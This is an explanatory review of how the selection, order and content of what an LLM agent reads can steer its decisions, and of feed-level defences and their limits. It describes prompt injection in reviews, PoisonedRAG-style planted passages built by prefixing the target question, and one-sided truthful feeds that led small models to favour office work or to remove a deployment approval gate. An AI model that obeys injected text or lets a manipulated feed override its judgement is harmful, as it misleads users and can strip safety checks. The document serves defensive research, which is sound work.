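# Reordering, diversifying and filtering what an LLM agent reads: defences against manipulated context and their limits

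## How the choice of reading material can steer an agent

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a great deal of text to continue whatever text it receives. An LLM agent uses such a model to carry out tasks, such as comparing products, searching the web or answering questions from a company's files. The model cannot read the whole web or all of the company's files, so another program first chooses a small number of items for it. These items, which may be posts, web pages, passages or stored memories, make up the agent's feed. Anyone who controls this choice can influence what the agent concludes without changing the model.

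A feed-level defence changes which items the model receives, or their order, before the model reads them. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, point to two commercial systems that already depend on feeds. Grok can search posts and read timelines on the social network X, and Reddit's AI search summarises posts and comments from many communities.

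### From a collection to a feed

The arrangement that researchers have studied most is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers a question from passages fetched from a document collection. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of attacks and defences, describe the standard version in two stages. In the first, an encoder E turns the question q and every document Dᵢ in the collection D into a list of numbers, and texts on similar subjects get similar lists. A function σ scores how close each document is to the question. The retriever then returns the k documents with the highest scores, the top-k:

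R(q, D) = Topₖ { σ(E(q), E(Dᵢ)) }

In the second stage, the model F receives the question, the retrieved documents and a fixed instruction P, and produces the answer y = F(q, R(q, D), P). The collection D affects the answer only through R, so with k = 5 the document in sixth place has no effect, however good it is. The score σ measures closeness of subject, not truth or whether the five retrieved documents are typical of the rest.

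Other systems also select what an agent reads, using different rules. *Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context* (Usman, 2026) lists search engines that rank pages, recommenders that choose posts, and memory systems that select which past events to return to an agent.

### Ten reviews, five places

Suppose an agent has to decide whether to buy a vacuum cleaner. Ten customers have reviewed it honestly. Five liked its suction, and five complained that the battery died within a year. The agent sees five of the ten reviews. Someone who wants a sale can interfere in four ways.

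The crudest way for a seller to steer an agent is to hide an instruction in a review, such as a line telling AI assistants to recommend the product and disregard everything else. This is prompt injection, and it works when the model obeys text it should have treated as information. The seller could instead post a false review that contains no command, such as a glowing account of a battery test that never took place.

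A selection can be biased without anyone writing or altering a word, as when the ranking program passes on the five favourable reviews and leaves out the other five. Finally, the seller can change only the order. The agent then gets the same five reviews it would have received anyway, say three favourable and two not, but with the favourable ones at the top.

A scanner that inspects items one at a time may catch the hidden command and, with luck, the invented battery test, but it can't detect the biased selection. It judges each review on its own, so a favourable review gets the same verdict in a one-sided feed as in a balanced one. A scanner strict enough to block these five reviews would also block them in every honest feed. Usman writes that a content filter then has "no single malicious string to remove". Usman also tested selection and order separately, in experiments covered in a later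 section. Selection changed the decisions of one small model, while order had no detectable effect on them.

The manipulation can be detected only by comparing the five selected reviews with the full ten. There are 252 ways to choose five reviews out of ten, and only one contains all five favourable reviews, so a random draw would produce it about 0.4% of the time. A person who had all ten reviews would be suspicious at once. The agent cannot make this calculation because it receives only the five favourable reviews, and its input would look the same if all ten customers had been happy.

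An attacker who does not run the ranking program can still bias what it selects. The survey *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026) describes "jamming" documents, which make correct evidence harder for the system to reach or use. A feed's integrity therefore depends both on whether bad items exist and on whether reliable ones stay retrievable and well ranked.

Hu and colleagues built a system of three LLM roles to test how far true material can mislead a model. A Writer assembles truthful fragments around a rumour, an Editor arranges them into a sequence of posts, and a Director checks the posts against the source records and asks for revisions. The posts never present the rumour as an established fact. In a case about the 2015 attack on the magazine Charlie Hebdo, the posts placed the police officer Ahmed Merabet near the start of events and later reported his death.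 The agent concluded that he was the first victim, which no post had established. The team tested 1,090 rumours from six news events on 14 models, with five runs for each rumour and model. Twelve of the models accepted the rumour in more than 65% of runs.

This is good evidence that checking each item's truth is not enough. It is weaker evidence about the effect of selection alone, since the Writer and Editor also chose the wording and order. That craft mattered a good deal, as the full system reached 77.0% acceptance on the Charlie Hebdo rumours, compared with 26.8% for a single model working from one prompt.

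### PoisonedRAG and the planted passage

Most of the defences were developed to counter false items, and mainly one attack. Zhong and colleagues had shown in 2023 that an attacker could plant strings of random characters that a retriever would return for many questions. But these strings rarely led the model to the answer the attacker wanted, because they didn't contain one.

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) identified two conditions that a planted passage must meet. It must rank in the top-k for the target question, and it must lead the model to the attacker's answer when the model reads it alone. They built each passage from two pieces, one for each condition. GPT-4 wrote about 30 words supporting the attacker's answer, such as a short notice that Tim Cook had joined OpenAI as its chief executive. They then put a copy of the target question in front so that the passage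 would rank highly, because the question is most similar to itself. An attacker can do this without access to the retriever, the model or the existing documents.

They planted five such passages per question in a collection of 2,681,468 texts taken from Wikipedia. The model, Google's PaLM 2, then gave the attacker's answer to 97 of 100 target questions. Without the attack, it had answered 70% of them correctly. The retriever gave the model five texts per question, nearly all of them planted, so the model saw little other text. An agent that could search repeatedly before answering gave the attacker's answer somewhat less often, on 52% to 72% of questions depending on the dataset. Rewording the question before retrieval, as a defence, reduced the attack's success rate only from 97% to 87%.

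PoisonedRAG became a standard test for later defences, and Tran and colleagues used it as one of four starting points for their survey. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) objected that the attack works only when the retrieved texts include more planted ones than ones with the correct answer. That claim seems too strong. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, reran the attack on Llama-3-8B, a small open model from 2024, with a single planted passage per question. The attacker's answer appeared in 60 of 100 responses, compared with 17 with no planted passages and 96 with five. Some of those 60 responses mentioned the answer only to doubt it; an LLM judge counted 35 that endorsed it. So one passage is often enough, but a retrieved majority (more than half of the top-k) makes the attack far more dependable.

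Newer models resist some of this. *Poisoned Playbooks* (2026) tested AI security agents that consult write-ups of earlier break-ins, and found that Claude Opus 4.6 rejected some planted claims that Opus 4 had adopted, although it still accepted others. Whether a planted claim succeeded depended partly on whether the agent had evidence that could refute it. Better knowledge therefore gives an agent some protection against a false review, but much less against a selection of true reviews, because they contain no false claims to refute.

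### What each defence has to know

Tran and colleagues sort defences by the stage at which they act: retrieval, reranking, answer generation, and tracing a bad answer back to its source. Grouping defences by method is more useful for understanding what reaches the model.

Mixing adds items from outside the suspect selection, for example a few reviews drawn at random from the shop's full list. It requires a second source that the manipulator does not control and some idea of a fair mixture. Reordering moves the more credible items up, or shuffles the list so that no item consistently benefits from its position. Ranking by credibility requires someone to supply the scores, and neither kind of reordering can restore the five missing reviews.

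Diversity rules limit how many similar items can enter the feed. They are hard to apply because five near-identical complaints about a battery may come from one rival with five accounts or from five customers with dead batteries, and the text alone may not show which. Filtering removes items based on their wording, writer or time of arrival. Filtering by wording requires a sign that does not also appear in honest writing. Filtering by writer or time requires records of accounts and dates, which often do not accompany the text.

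With separate reading and voting, the model answers from each item on its own and a program combines the answers. This changes how the model uses the feed but not what the feed contains, so the result still depends on which items are in it. Voting protects against one misleading review in five, but if all five reviews are favourable, the vote is unanimous for the verdict the seller wants.

### Measuring a defence

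Three rates recur in the experiments. The attack success rate is the share of trials in which the model gives the attacker's answer. Clean accuracy is the share of correct answers on unmanipulated input. The false-positive rate is the share of clean items or feeds that a detector wrongly flags.

A defence can do very well on the first and still be useless. Suppose, with hypothetical counts, that two filters are each applied to 100 manipulated feeds and 100 clean ones, and that the agent declines to answer whenever the filter flags a feed.

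| | Attacker's answer, of 100 manipulated feeds | Correct answer, of 100 clean feeds | Clean feeds flagged, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 80 | 85 | 0 |
| Strict filter | 4 | 34 | 60 |
| Mild filter | 32 | 83 | 2 |

Judged by attack success alone, the strict filter is easily the best, but an agent that never answers would score better still, with a rate of zero. The strict filter also makes the agent lose more than half of its correct answers on clean input. This problem is worse when manipulated feeds are rare. If one feed in 100 is manipulated, then out of 10,000 feeds the strict filter stops 95 of the 100 manipulated ones and 5,940 of the 9,900 clean ones.

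High false-positive rates occur in practice. In *The One-Pixel of Reasoning* (2026), Hu, Sun and colleagues added a single sentence, meant to be supported by the source, to the evidence given to a model, then asked LLM judges to find it. The judges flagged about a quarter of the clean inputs on medical questions and about 2% on computer code. They identified the exact sentence no more than 9% of the time in either field.

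An attack success rate means little without its denominator. The attack in the same work overturned an average of 54.9% of answers in proprietary models and 80.0% in models with public weights, but these rates cover only questions that the model had first answered correctly, and the attacker could try up to ten different sentences on each. Zou and colleagues divided by all target questions, including those the model would have got wrong anyway, so comparing the 80% with their 97% can't show which attack is stronger.

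Defences can also cause wrong answers. To catch these, Dahal and Xiong saved four answers to each question, from clean and from poisoned passages, with and without the defence. One defence they adapted, TrustRAG, filters out suspicious passages and then has the model weigh the rest against its own knowledge. With one planted passage, it appeared from word matching to remove the attacker's answer from 20 responses and introduce it into 20 others. Reading all 40 by hand confirmed 16 of the removals but only 6 of the introductions, so the defence had helped overall. In the other 14 apparent introductions, the model had named the attacker's answer while questioning it. How much the defence harmed answers to clean questions remained unknown, since the LLM judge could not decide whether 147 of the 200 answers were correct.

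### The objection that updating is what retrieval is for

Usman argues that biased selection becomes a problem when an agent or its developer treats an untrusted selector's output as representative. This answers a natural objection that biased selection is not an attack at all, since people give an agent documents so that it will change its answer. Usman accepts that an agent should think less of a vacuum cleaner after reading five complaints about dead batteries. The error is to assume that those five reviews represent customers in general.

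*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) makes the reply precise with simulations in which scientists test a new treatment that is slightly better than the old one, which succeeds half the time. Policy makers read some of the scientists' results and revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence. A propagandist reads all the results and sends the policy makers only the genuine ones that happen to favour the old treatment.

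Suppose the new treatment succeeds 60% of the time, the rival hypothesis is that it succeeds 40% of the time, and each study treats ten patients, all values within the range they tried. By luck alone, about 17% of honest studies will record fewer than five successes. A study with four successes is 2.25 times as likely under the rival hypothesis, so a reader who takes it at face value divides the odds on the new treatment by 2.25. After five such studies, the reader has divided them by about 58. The studies are real and the arithmetic is right, but the reader has not allowed for the studies that the propagandist held back. In many of the simulations, the scientists settled on the truth while the policy makers became nearly certain of the opposite. Policy makers who heard directly from more of the scientists were harder to fool.

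People make the same mistake in the laboratory. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) asked participants to estimate the average of six random numbers between 50 and 150. Participants first guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A computer then showed them mainly numbers on the side they had guessed, and they knew this rule. Suppose a participant who guessed high sees 130, 110, 150 and 110, which average 125. The two hidden numbers must be below 100, with an expected average of 70, so the right estimate is about 107. A substantial fraction of participants just averaged the numbers they saw. Reminding participants to think about the unseen numbers cut this neglect by about half, whereas in Usman's tests a warning about biased ranking did not reliably help language models.

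Enke's participants could correct their estimates because they knew how the computer chose what to show them. An agent with five reviews usually does not know how they were chosen, and it cannot safely assume that opinion is evenly split. If nine customers in ten disliked the vacuum cleaner, a feed with equal numbers on each side would mislead the agent in the seller's favour. Weatherall and colleagues found this effect in a version of their model that replaced the propagandist with journalists. Journalists who tried to be fair to both sides could push public belief the way the industry wanted.

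## Mixing ordinary posts back into a one-sided feed

An obvious remedy for a one-sided feed is to put ordinary posts back into it. Usman tested this in the first version of *Adversarial Feeds Steer LLM Agent Decisions Against Their Defaults* (June 2026). An agent scrolled through a simulated social feed for ten turns, receiving five posts per turn and recording a reaction to each. It then had to recommend whether a company should adopt a full return to the office, a hybrid arrangement, or a remote-first policy. The question was worded the same way in every run, and only the feed changed. Most conditions had 20 runs.

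Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote the first set of posts. The ordinary pool held 500 posts on five topics, and the adversarial pool held 50 posts that all argued for a return to the office. The agent saw only ordinary posts in the baseline and only adversarial posts in the full attack.

### How much of the feed the attacker needs

Llama 3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, recommended remote-first in every baseline run but in only half of the runs under full attack. Google's Gemma 4-e4b already leaned towards hybrid at baseline and chose it every time under attack. Two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 stayed close to hybrid throughout. Models like these are saturated, which means they give almost the same answer whatever they read, so they resist a one-sided feed but would also ignore a fair one.

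Usman also tried the attack on other decisions, with new posts for each. One was whether to remove an approval gate that software must pass before deployment. Gemma 4 never chose to remove the gate after reading ordinary posts, but it began to do so under attack. It also moved towards the attacker's choice on universal basic income, but not on a question about access controls. Llama did not change its answer on whether to adopt a vendor. The approval gate is the most worrying case, because an agent with that authority could remove a safety check after reading only opinions.

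Posts in favour of remote work did not change Llama's recommendations. It had already recommended remote-first in every run, so the rate could not rise. Usman treated this as an instance of a general rule that a feed can steer a model only against its default, but the October version of the study withdrew that claim.

Usman varied the number of adversarial posts in each batch of five from zero to five to find out how many the attack needs. With zero or one, Llama's recommendations did not visibly change. With two, it still chose remote-first in 90% of runs, and the rate kept falling as more were added, reaching 65% with all five. Usman places the threshold for the attack near two posts in five.

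If that threshold were general, defenders could leave some bad posts in place as long as they kept the proportion low. Other experiments give little support for this. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) tested systems that search for sources and write up their findings. With no misleading documents, none of the systems reached the planted false conclusion. One misleading document produced it in 54.7% of cases on average, and five produced it in 58.3%. In *The Facade of Truth* (2026), a single piece of fabricated evidence, refined over three rounds, raised GPT-5's measured belief in a false claim to 85.4%, and further pieces added less and less.

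These studies used false claims, whereas Usman's posts argued for a policy. A model that lacks the relevant fact may accept a false claim from one source, while an argument for office work has to compete with the model's existing views on remote work. But Cisneros-Velarde (2026), in *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, found no consistent relation between the number of arguments and the number of changed answers either, after giving five models three to seven one-sentence arguments on disputed questions. Arguments borrowed from a different question changed fewer answers, so the content mattered. The threshold of two in five therefore describes one small model, one question and one set of posts.

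### Two defences on Llama

Usman tested two defences against the full attack. One, balanced exposure, replaced some of the adversarial posts with ordinary ones. The other, ranking disclosure, kept all the adversarial posts but warned the agent how the feed had been ranked. Usman then repeated the comparison with a second set of posts written by Gemma. The figures are the share of runs in which Llama recommended remote-first.

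| Writer of the posts | Ordinary feed | Full attack | Balanced exposure | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 100% | 50% | 95% | 85% |
| Gemma | 100% | 5% | 65% | 45% |

All four defended results differ from the full attack by more than chance would easily explain. Usman comments, correctly, that the defences restored more in absolute terms where the attack was stronger. Balanced exposure restored 45 percentage points with Claude's posts and 60 with Gemma's. But the defences did worse against the stronger attack as a share of what was lost. The attack had taken away 50 points with Claude's posts and 95 with Gemma's, so balanced exposure recovered 90% of the loss with Claude's and 63% with Gemma's, while the warning's share fell from 70% to 42%. After balancing, one run in 20 still ended differently from the baseline with Claude's posts, compared with seven in 20 with Gemma's.

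Gemma 4 recommended hybrid in every run under attack, and neither balanced posts nor the warning changed that. Usman suggests that the model's tendency to recommend hybrid may have left little scope for the defences to have an effect. That is plausible, but it also means that this test could hardly have detected an effective defence.

The cells are small enough for a few runs to matter. Llama's 50% under full attack is ten runs out of 20, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 30% to 70%. The full attack also appears twice, with 50% in the comparison of defences and 65% in the dose-response runs. Chance can easily explain this 15-point gap, yet it is wider than the ten points between balanced exposure and the warning with Claude's posts. Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least this large, gives p-values of about 0.60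 for Claude's posts and 0.34 for Gemma's when it compares the two defences. The data therefore show that both defences helped Llama, but not that balancing was better.

The 20 runs may also be less independent than they look. A full attack uses ten batches of five posts, and the adversarial pool contains exactly 50 posts. If no post appeared twice in a run, every full attack used the same 50 posts in a different order. More runs of this kind would measure the effect of those posts more precisely, but they wouldn't show whether another attacker's posts would have a similar effect.

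### What "balanced exposure" was

The balanced feed had two adversarial and three ordinary posts in each batch, a mixture also tested in the dose-response runs. Llama ended up remote-first in 90% of runs in the dose-response test and 95% when the mixture was used as a defence, a difference of one run in 20. Balanced exposure was the attack at a lower dose, so the experiment shows that Llama is steered less when the attacker controls less of the feed, but not how a defender could reduce the attacker's share.

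This was easy in the experiment because the program that assembled the feed took ordinary posts from one file and adversarial posts from another. A real agent receives posts without such labels, so a defender would need a way to tell the two kinds apart, as well as the clean second source that any mixing requires. A defender who had both would have no reason to keep two adversarial posts in every batch, since Llama behaved as it did at baseline when there were none.

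A more realistic version would reserve three places in each batch for posts drawn at random from an independent source and let the suspect ranker fill the other two. This requires no judgement about individual posts. It would cap the attacker's share at two in five if the independent source was not also manipulated. That cap might still be too high, because at the same share Llama lost five points with Claude's posts and 35 with Gemma's.

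The word "balanced" is also misleading about the opinions in the feed. Usman added three ordinary posts rather than matching each post in favour of office work with one in favour of remote work. Ordinary posts can influence a model too. Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Reading Too Much into Context*, gave five open models Reddit passages before asking them to choose between two options. Passages that took no side still raised the models' preference for remote work by 7.87 percentage points, compared with no passage. Such filler could move the answer in the direction Usman counted as recovery.

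Adding criticism to offset praise can also go wrong. In another experiment, Zheng and colleagues asked models to find the cheapest product that met a list of requirements, and showed them a review of one product's packaging, appearance or other features that were not on the list. A favourable review of a wrong product raised the probability of choosing it by about 19 percentage points, and an unfavourable review raised it by about 17. For the agent choosing a vacuum cleaner, a few complaints about one vacuum's colour might draw more attention to that vacuum and help the seller. The effect may be weaker for complaints that bear on the decision, such as dead batteries, but the researchers deliberately left these out of the reviews.

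### Balancing by stance

Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, tested a defence that does balance opinions. They collected 210 questions on 42 disputed public issues and planted up to seven documents per issue, all taking the same side. The documents relied on real sources, and two human annotators examined 252 of them and accepted the factual claims in every one. The attack is therefore closer to Usman's than to PoisonedRAG, which planted false passages.

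Their defence works between the retriever and the model. A small classifier labels each of the 20 highest-ranked documents as for, against or neutral. A fixed rule then passes on the highest-ranked two for, two against and one neutral. If the top 20 include too few of one kind, the search continues down to the fiftieth document. The full method also adds an instruction to weigh both sides evenly. Another model scored each answer +1 if it supported the proposal in the question, −1 if it opposed it and 0 if it did neither. The table shows the average scores for Claude Opus 4.8 under the heaviest attack.

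| Side taken by the planted documents | No defence | Five at random from the top 20 | Instruction only | Balancing only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For | +0.373 | +0.330 | +0.256 | +0.153 | +0.024 |
| Against | −0.325 | −0.234 | −0.291 | +0.038 | +0.019 |

Without a defence, the five documents that reached the model included an average of 1.7 planted ones in the first row and 1.4 in the second. Both averages are below Usman's threshold of two in five, yet the planted documents still biased a model far stronger than Llama 3.2-3B. The number of planted documents is also a poor guide to the damage. A random draw let through 1.27 planted documents supporting the proposal and balancing let through 1.18, yet the random draw left more than twice as much bias. The documents that fill the remaining places matter a great deal, and random ones from a tainted list are a weak substitute for ones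 that argue the other side.

The classifier makes the judgement that Usman took for granted, and it labelled about 90% of the planted documents correctly. But each answer rests on five documents, and when the planted documents were in favour, at least one of the five was mislabelled in 30.5% of questions. In a question about electronic voting machines, two planted texts supported the machines by attacking online voting. The classifier mislabelled both as opposed because of their hostile tone, so they took places reserved for the other side. The model received four documents in favour and none against, and the number of planted ones rose from three to four. An attacker who knew the rule could write such texts on purpose, but the tests did not include an adaptive attacker.

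The rule also works only if documents of every kind exist. On whether pharmacies should sell birth control without a prescription, the classifier found no neutral document in the top 50, so a third document in favour took the free place. Shortages like this affected only 10 of 420 cases, but the questions came from a published list of controversies, where both sides have plenty of material. An agent with a more obscure question would run into shortages more often. Where the evidence does point one way, giving each side two places would repeat the mistake of Weatherall and colleagues' even-handed journalists.

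On disputed questions with no planted documents, the full method changed the average score only slightly, from +0.043 to +0.033. In blind ratings by GPT-5.4, coverage of the arguments rose from 4.0 to 4.5 out of 5, while accuracy and support from the sources stayed about the same. Classifying 20 documents on a graphics processor took about 1.5% as long as writing an answer, compared with about 16% on an ordinary processor.

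### The warning as a comparison

Usman's warning changes the prompt and leaves the same 50 adversarial posts in the feed. It is a useful baseline because it takes almost no effort to add and needs neither a second source nor a classifier, so a defence that changes the feed ought to do better. On Llama, balanced exposure scored higher than the warning with both sets of posts, but 20 runs per cell were too few to establish the difference. Yang and colleagues' results make a stronger case for changing the feed. Balancing alone removed more of the bias than their instruction alone, at both attack strengths they compared and in both directions. The instruction can't supply an argument that is missing from all five documents, though it did help further once the documents were balanced.

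A warning can also appear to protect a model from what it reads because it changes the model's default choices. Zheng and colleagues told models to evaluate what they read critically, and measured how far accounts of failures pushed them towards cautious decisions. The reminder reduced this effect by about 37%. But it also made the models more cautious when they had read nothing beforehand, lowering their rate of less cautious choices from about 43% to 34%, so part of the reduction came from the change in baseline. Usman tested the warning only with the full attack, never with an ordinary feed, so the experiment could not show whether the warning helped Llama to discount a biased selection or changed its recommendation regardless of the posts.

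Two further cautions apply to both defences. Usman reports that small changes to the format of the final question could hide or reveal the effect of a feed, so the percentages apply only to the question format used. In a preliminary trial, a frontier model kept its default under the attack that had shifted the small models. This is only weak reassurance, because Zheng and colleagues found that single passages had large effects on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.7. After one account of failures, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of less cautious choices fell from about 50% to under 1%. The researchers had turned off its extended reasoning and asked only for a choice between two options, so an agent that can reason at length might behave differently.

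### What else changed along with the opinions

Reviewers of the first version objected that the adversarial and ordinary posts differed in more than the side they took. A model had written the adversarial posts as a separate pool, with the aim of persuading, so they could also differ in rhetoric and in how closely they addressed remote work. Gemma wrote a second set of posts, which showed that the effect did not depend on Claude's style, but this set had the same division into ordinary and persuasive posts.

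The objection applies to the defence as much as to the attack. Replacing three adversarial posts in each batch under balanced exposure reduced the number of arguments for office work, but it also removed persuasive writing and may have added less relevant material. Any of these changes could have helped Llama return to its earlier answer. If the persuasive tone had the most influence on Llama, a defender would do better to rewrite posts in neutral language than to look for opposing ones. Usman's October experiment separated some of these factors by drawing both sides from a single matched pool.

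The reviewers also pointed out that the first version had no runs without a feed. Its baseline of 100% remote-first came from agents that had already read 50 ordinary posts, so it could not show whether Llama favoured remote work on its own or because of those posts.

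## Repeating the feed experiment with matched posts

In October 2026 Usman replaced the June version with a revision based on new experiments, which answer several of these objections. For the new controls, Usman used a single pool of 100 posts balanced by stance and intensity, so the pool as a whole favours neither side and forceful posts are equally common on both sides.

Suppose the five favourable reviews of a vacuum cleaner are long and vivid, while the five complaints are one line each. An agent that recommends the vacuum cleaner after reading the favourable reviews may have responded to their opinion, their length or their vividness. Matching the reviews makes length and vividness much weaker explanations. It can't remove every difference, because one of two equally forceful posts may still make the better argument. The new experiments therefore compare these particular arguments for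 each side, but they are still much cleaner than the June comparison.

### The paired contrast

Each decision gets a score from 0 to 2. The most office-friendly option scores 0, the middle option 1 and the most remote-friendly option 2. Usman measures the effect of a feed by comparing runs with opposite feeds:

contrast = (mean decision after office-leaning posts) − (mean decision after remote-leaning posts)

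A negative contrast means the decisions followed the posts, and zero means the average decision was the same whichever side the posts took. Suppose that in 34 of 50 pairs of runs, the agent chooses remote-first (2) after the remote-leaning posts and hybrid (1) after the office-leaning ones, and in the other 16 it chooses the same option both times. The differences add up to −34, so the contrast is −34/50 = −0.68.

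Different results can produce the same contrast. Seventeen pairs that each moved two steps, from 2 to 0, would also give −0.68. So would averages of 1.90 and 1.22, or of 1.34 and 0.66, although the agent mostly favoured remote work in the first case and mostly did not in the second. The contrast measures how much the choice of posts mattered, but not which side moved the agent more.

In return, the contrast doesn't depend on the choice of baseline, which can change a result a lot. Zheng and colleagues gave models real Reddit opinions about work arrangements. Compared with no passage, an opinion favouring remote work raised the probability of choosing it by about 20 percentage points, while an opinion favouring the office raised the probability of choosing the office by only about 8. Compared with a neutral passage on the same subject, the effects were about 12 and 16 points, because the neutral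 passages had themselves moved the models towards remote work. The gap between the two opinion conditions was 27.83 points with either baseline.

### Composition against order

Usman ran two controls with the matched pool. One changed which posts the agent received, and the other changed only their order. For Llama 3.2-3B, changing the posts produced a contrast of −0.68, while changing the order produced −0.06, which was not statistically significant. Gemma 4 was saturated in both tests.

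The first result settles the main objection to the June experiment, at least for Llama. The attack worked with ordinary posts from a balanced pool, provided that the selection took them from one side, so it did not need persuasive posts written for the purpose. Shuffling a one-sided feed would therefore have done little to protect Llama, whereas changing the mix of posts could have done a lot.

The result on order is much narrower because it rests on one small model, Llama. Gemma 4 is uninformative here, since a model that ignores what the posts say will also ignore their order. In 50 pairs, a contrast of −0.06 could come from three decisions that each moved one step in the same direction, and three changes would all agree by chance a quarter of the time. The data are compatible with order having no effect or a small effect on Llama, but are hard to reconcile with an effect as large as that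 of composition.

A small average effect can also hide many individual changes that cancel out. Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, found this in a benchmark that tests whether attacks on agents succeed. A new random seed, which changed only the order of the agent's tools, altered up to 17% of the individual results for one agent, but no agent's overall attack success rate moved by more than five percentage points. They also gave seven LLM judges the same evidence in different orders and asked whether to allow 98 proposed actions. Six judges changed their decision on 17% to 91% of the actions, and the seventh on 7%. An arbitrary refusal still affects the person who made the request, even if an arbitrary approval elsewhere offsets it in the average.

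Models also differ too much in their response to order for two of them to represent the rest. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, wrote scenarios with conflicting reports and varied each report's position in the text independently of when the reported event happened. The table shows how much text position changed the share of answers favouring one of the two candidate conclusions, and the sign shows the direction of the change.

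| Model | Effect of text order, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −43.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | −13.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −2.3 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −0.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +20.8 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | +39.4 |

Two sizes of Qwen3.5 moved strongly in opposite directions. Testing only GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.7 might have suggested that order hardly matters. The format of the prompt also made a difference. When Zhang and colleagues added irrelevant material, the order effect in Qwen3.5-27B shrank from 41.8 to 16.0 points. Llama's result therefore depends on Usman's feed and question as much as on the model. In web search, the page ranked first can have a strong effect.

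Usman's control kept every post in the feed, but in a top-k system, reordering moves some items into the feed and others out. An attacker who controls the ranking therefore also controls the feed's composition, which is another reason not to dismiss ranking.

### Five documents as a test for forty-five

If some models follow a one-sided feed and others ignore it, a developer needs a small test to find out which kind they have. Usman proposes a counterfactual evidence audit. The agent makes six decisions after reading five office-leaning documents, and again after reading five matching remote-leaning ones. The decisions concern work policy, office investment, where to hire, performance, exceptions and team design. Usman uses the difference between the two answers for each decision to predict what the agent will do after reading 45 one-sided documents.

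None of the 45 documents appears among the five, so the test can't succeed just because the agent reacts the same way to the same text. Usman also fixed the protocol before trying it on three families of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The three families and six decisions give 18 combinations, each with a forecast and an outcome.

The forecasts put the cells in nearly the right order. Their rank correlation with the outcomes was 0.855, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relationship. The average error was 0.167 on the two-point scale. Predicting no effect in every cell would have given an average error of 0.436, which is also the average size of the actual effects. At reviewers' request, Usman later compared the audit with a forecast based on each task's average, which had an error of 0.369. Knowing which decisions are generally easier to sway therefore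 reduces the error a little, but testing the particular model reduces it far more.

A developer would probably use the audit to decide which tasks need protection. Usman classed 13 of the 18 effects as material (large enough to matter). The audit flagged nine cells and cleared the other nine.

| | Material effect with 45 documents | No material effect |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the audit | 9 | 0 |
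| Cleared by the audit | 4 | 5 |

There were no false positives, but only five cells were free of a material effect and so could have produced one. If these cells were independent, zero out of five would be compatible with a true false-positive rate as high as about 52%. They are not fully independent, because each run produced all six decisions together.

The four misses are the bigger problem. Of the nine cells that the audit cleared, four (44%) were materially affected, so a developer who removed protection from every cleared task would have exposed four vulnerable decisions. With so few cells, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 79%, but even the lower end would be too high for a certificate of safety.

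A negative result can be wrong because the five documents don't include the argument that would persuade the model, or because their effect is too small to detect while 45 documents have a larger one. An attacker who knows which five documents the audit uses can also look for different ones. The audit gives no information about decisions outside the fixed set it covers or about the model after its developer updates it.

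The audit can correctly flag a decision but get the direction of the effect wrong. This happened with the office investment decision for LFM2.5, a family of small open models from Liquid AI. The five documents moved that decision in one direction, and the 45 documents moved it in the other. The audit got the direction right for 12 of the 13 material effects. Usman presents it as a way to decide what to examine more closely, and the results support that use. The audit doesn't protect an agent by itself, because an agent that fails it keeps receiving the same feed until somebody changes the selection.

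### From a scrolling feed to a dossier

Much of the June effect might have come from the agent's recorded reactions to the posts, in the way that people sometimes become committed to an opinion by repeating it. Many retrieval systems put all the documents in one prompt and ask for an answer without first recording the model's reactions.

Usman tested this arrangement with a static dossier, a fixed set of documents that the agent receives at once. Among seven open-weight model families, those that the interactive feed steered more also tended to be steered more by the dossier (rank correlation 0.750, p = 0.033). One-sided evidence can therefore affect a decision without a long series of reactions, and testing a model with one interface gives some idea of how it will behave with the other.

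But seven models are very few for a correlation. Seven items can be ordered in 5,040 ways, and 167 of those agree with a given order at least this well, which gives the reported p-value of 0.033. That test counts only agreement in the expected direction, and one that also counted equally strong disagreement would give about 0.066, just above the usual limit of 0.05. A one-directional test is reasonable because Usman expected susceptibility to carry over, but the result is not strong enough to predict how any particular model will respond to a dossier.

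The warning was less effective than it had been in June. Usman now told the agents how the evidence had been selected, and measured whether this reduced the contrast between office-leaning and remote-leaning dossiers. The average reduction was 0.025 points, or one decision in 40 moving by one step. The p-value was 0.281, so chance would often produce a reduction of that size.

The paired test also removes the ambiguity in the June result, because a warning that moves both averages by the same amount does not change the contrast. A warning can reduce the contrast only by making the agent depend less on which side it has read.

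In a similar test by Zheng and colleagues, reminding models to remain objective reduced the gap between opposing Reddit opinions on housing, energy and work by only about 15% to 20%. Warnings may still work in some cases, especially as Usman's average over seven model families could hide a model that benefits. But a developer has no good reason to rely on a warning without testing it on the model and task it is meant for.

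### Which answer should a balancing defence restore?

Usman also gave the agents a balanced dossier and compared their decisions with those they made with no evidence. The balanced dossier shifted their decisions by 0.117 to 0.483 points, depending on the model family. The upper figure exceeds the average gap of 0.436 between opposite one-sided contexts in the audit. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because they come from different tests, but the shift is too large to ignore.

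The agent did not return to where it started, but whether that means balancing failed depends on where the agent ought to finish. As an invented example, suppose a model averages 2.0 with no evidence, 1.6 with balanced evidence and 1.3 with a one-sided office feed. A defence that balances the office feed moves the answer from 1.3 to 1.6. This repairs all of the damage if the target is the balanced answer, but only 0.3 of a 0.7-point loss, or 43%, if the target is the answer with no evidence.

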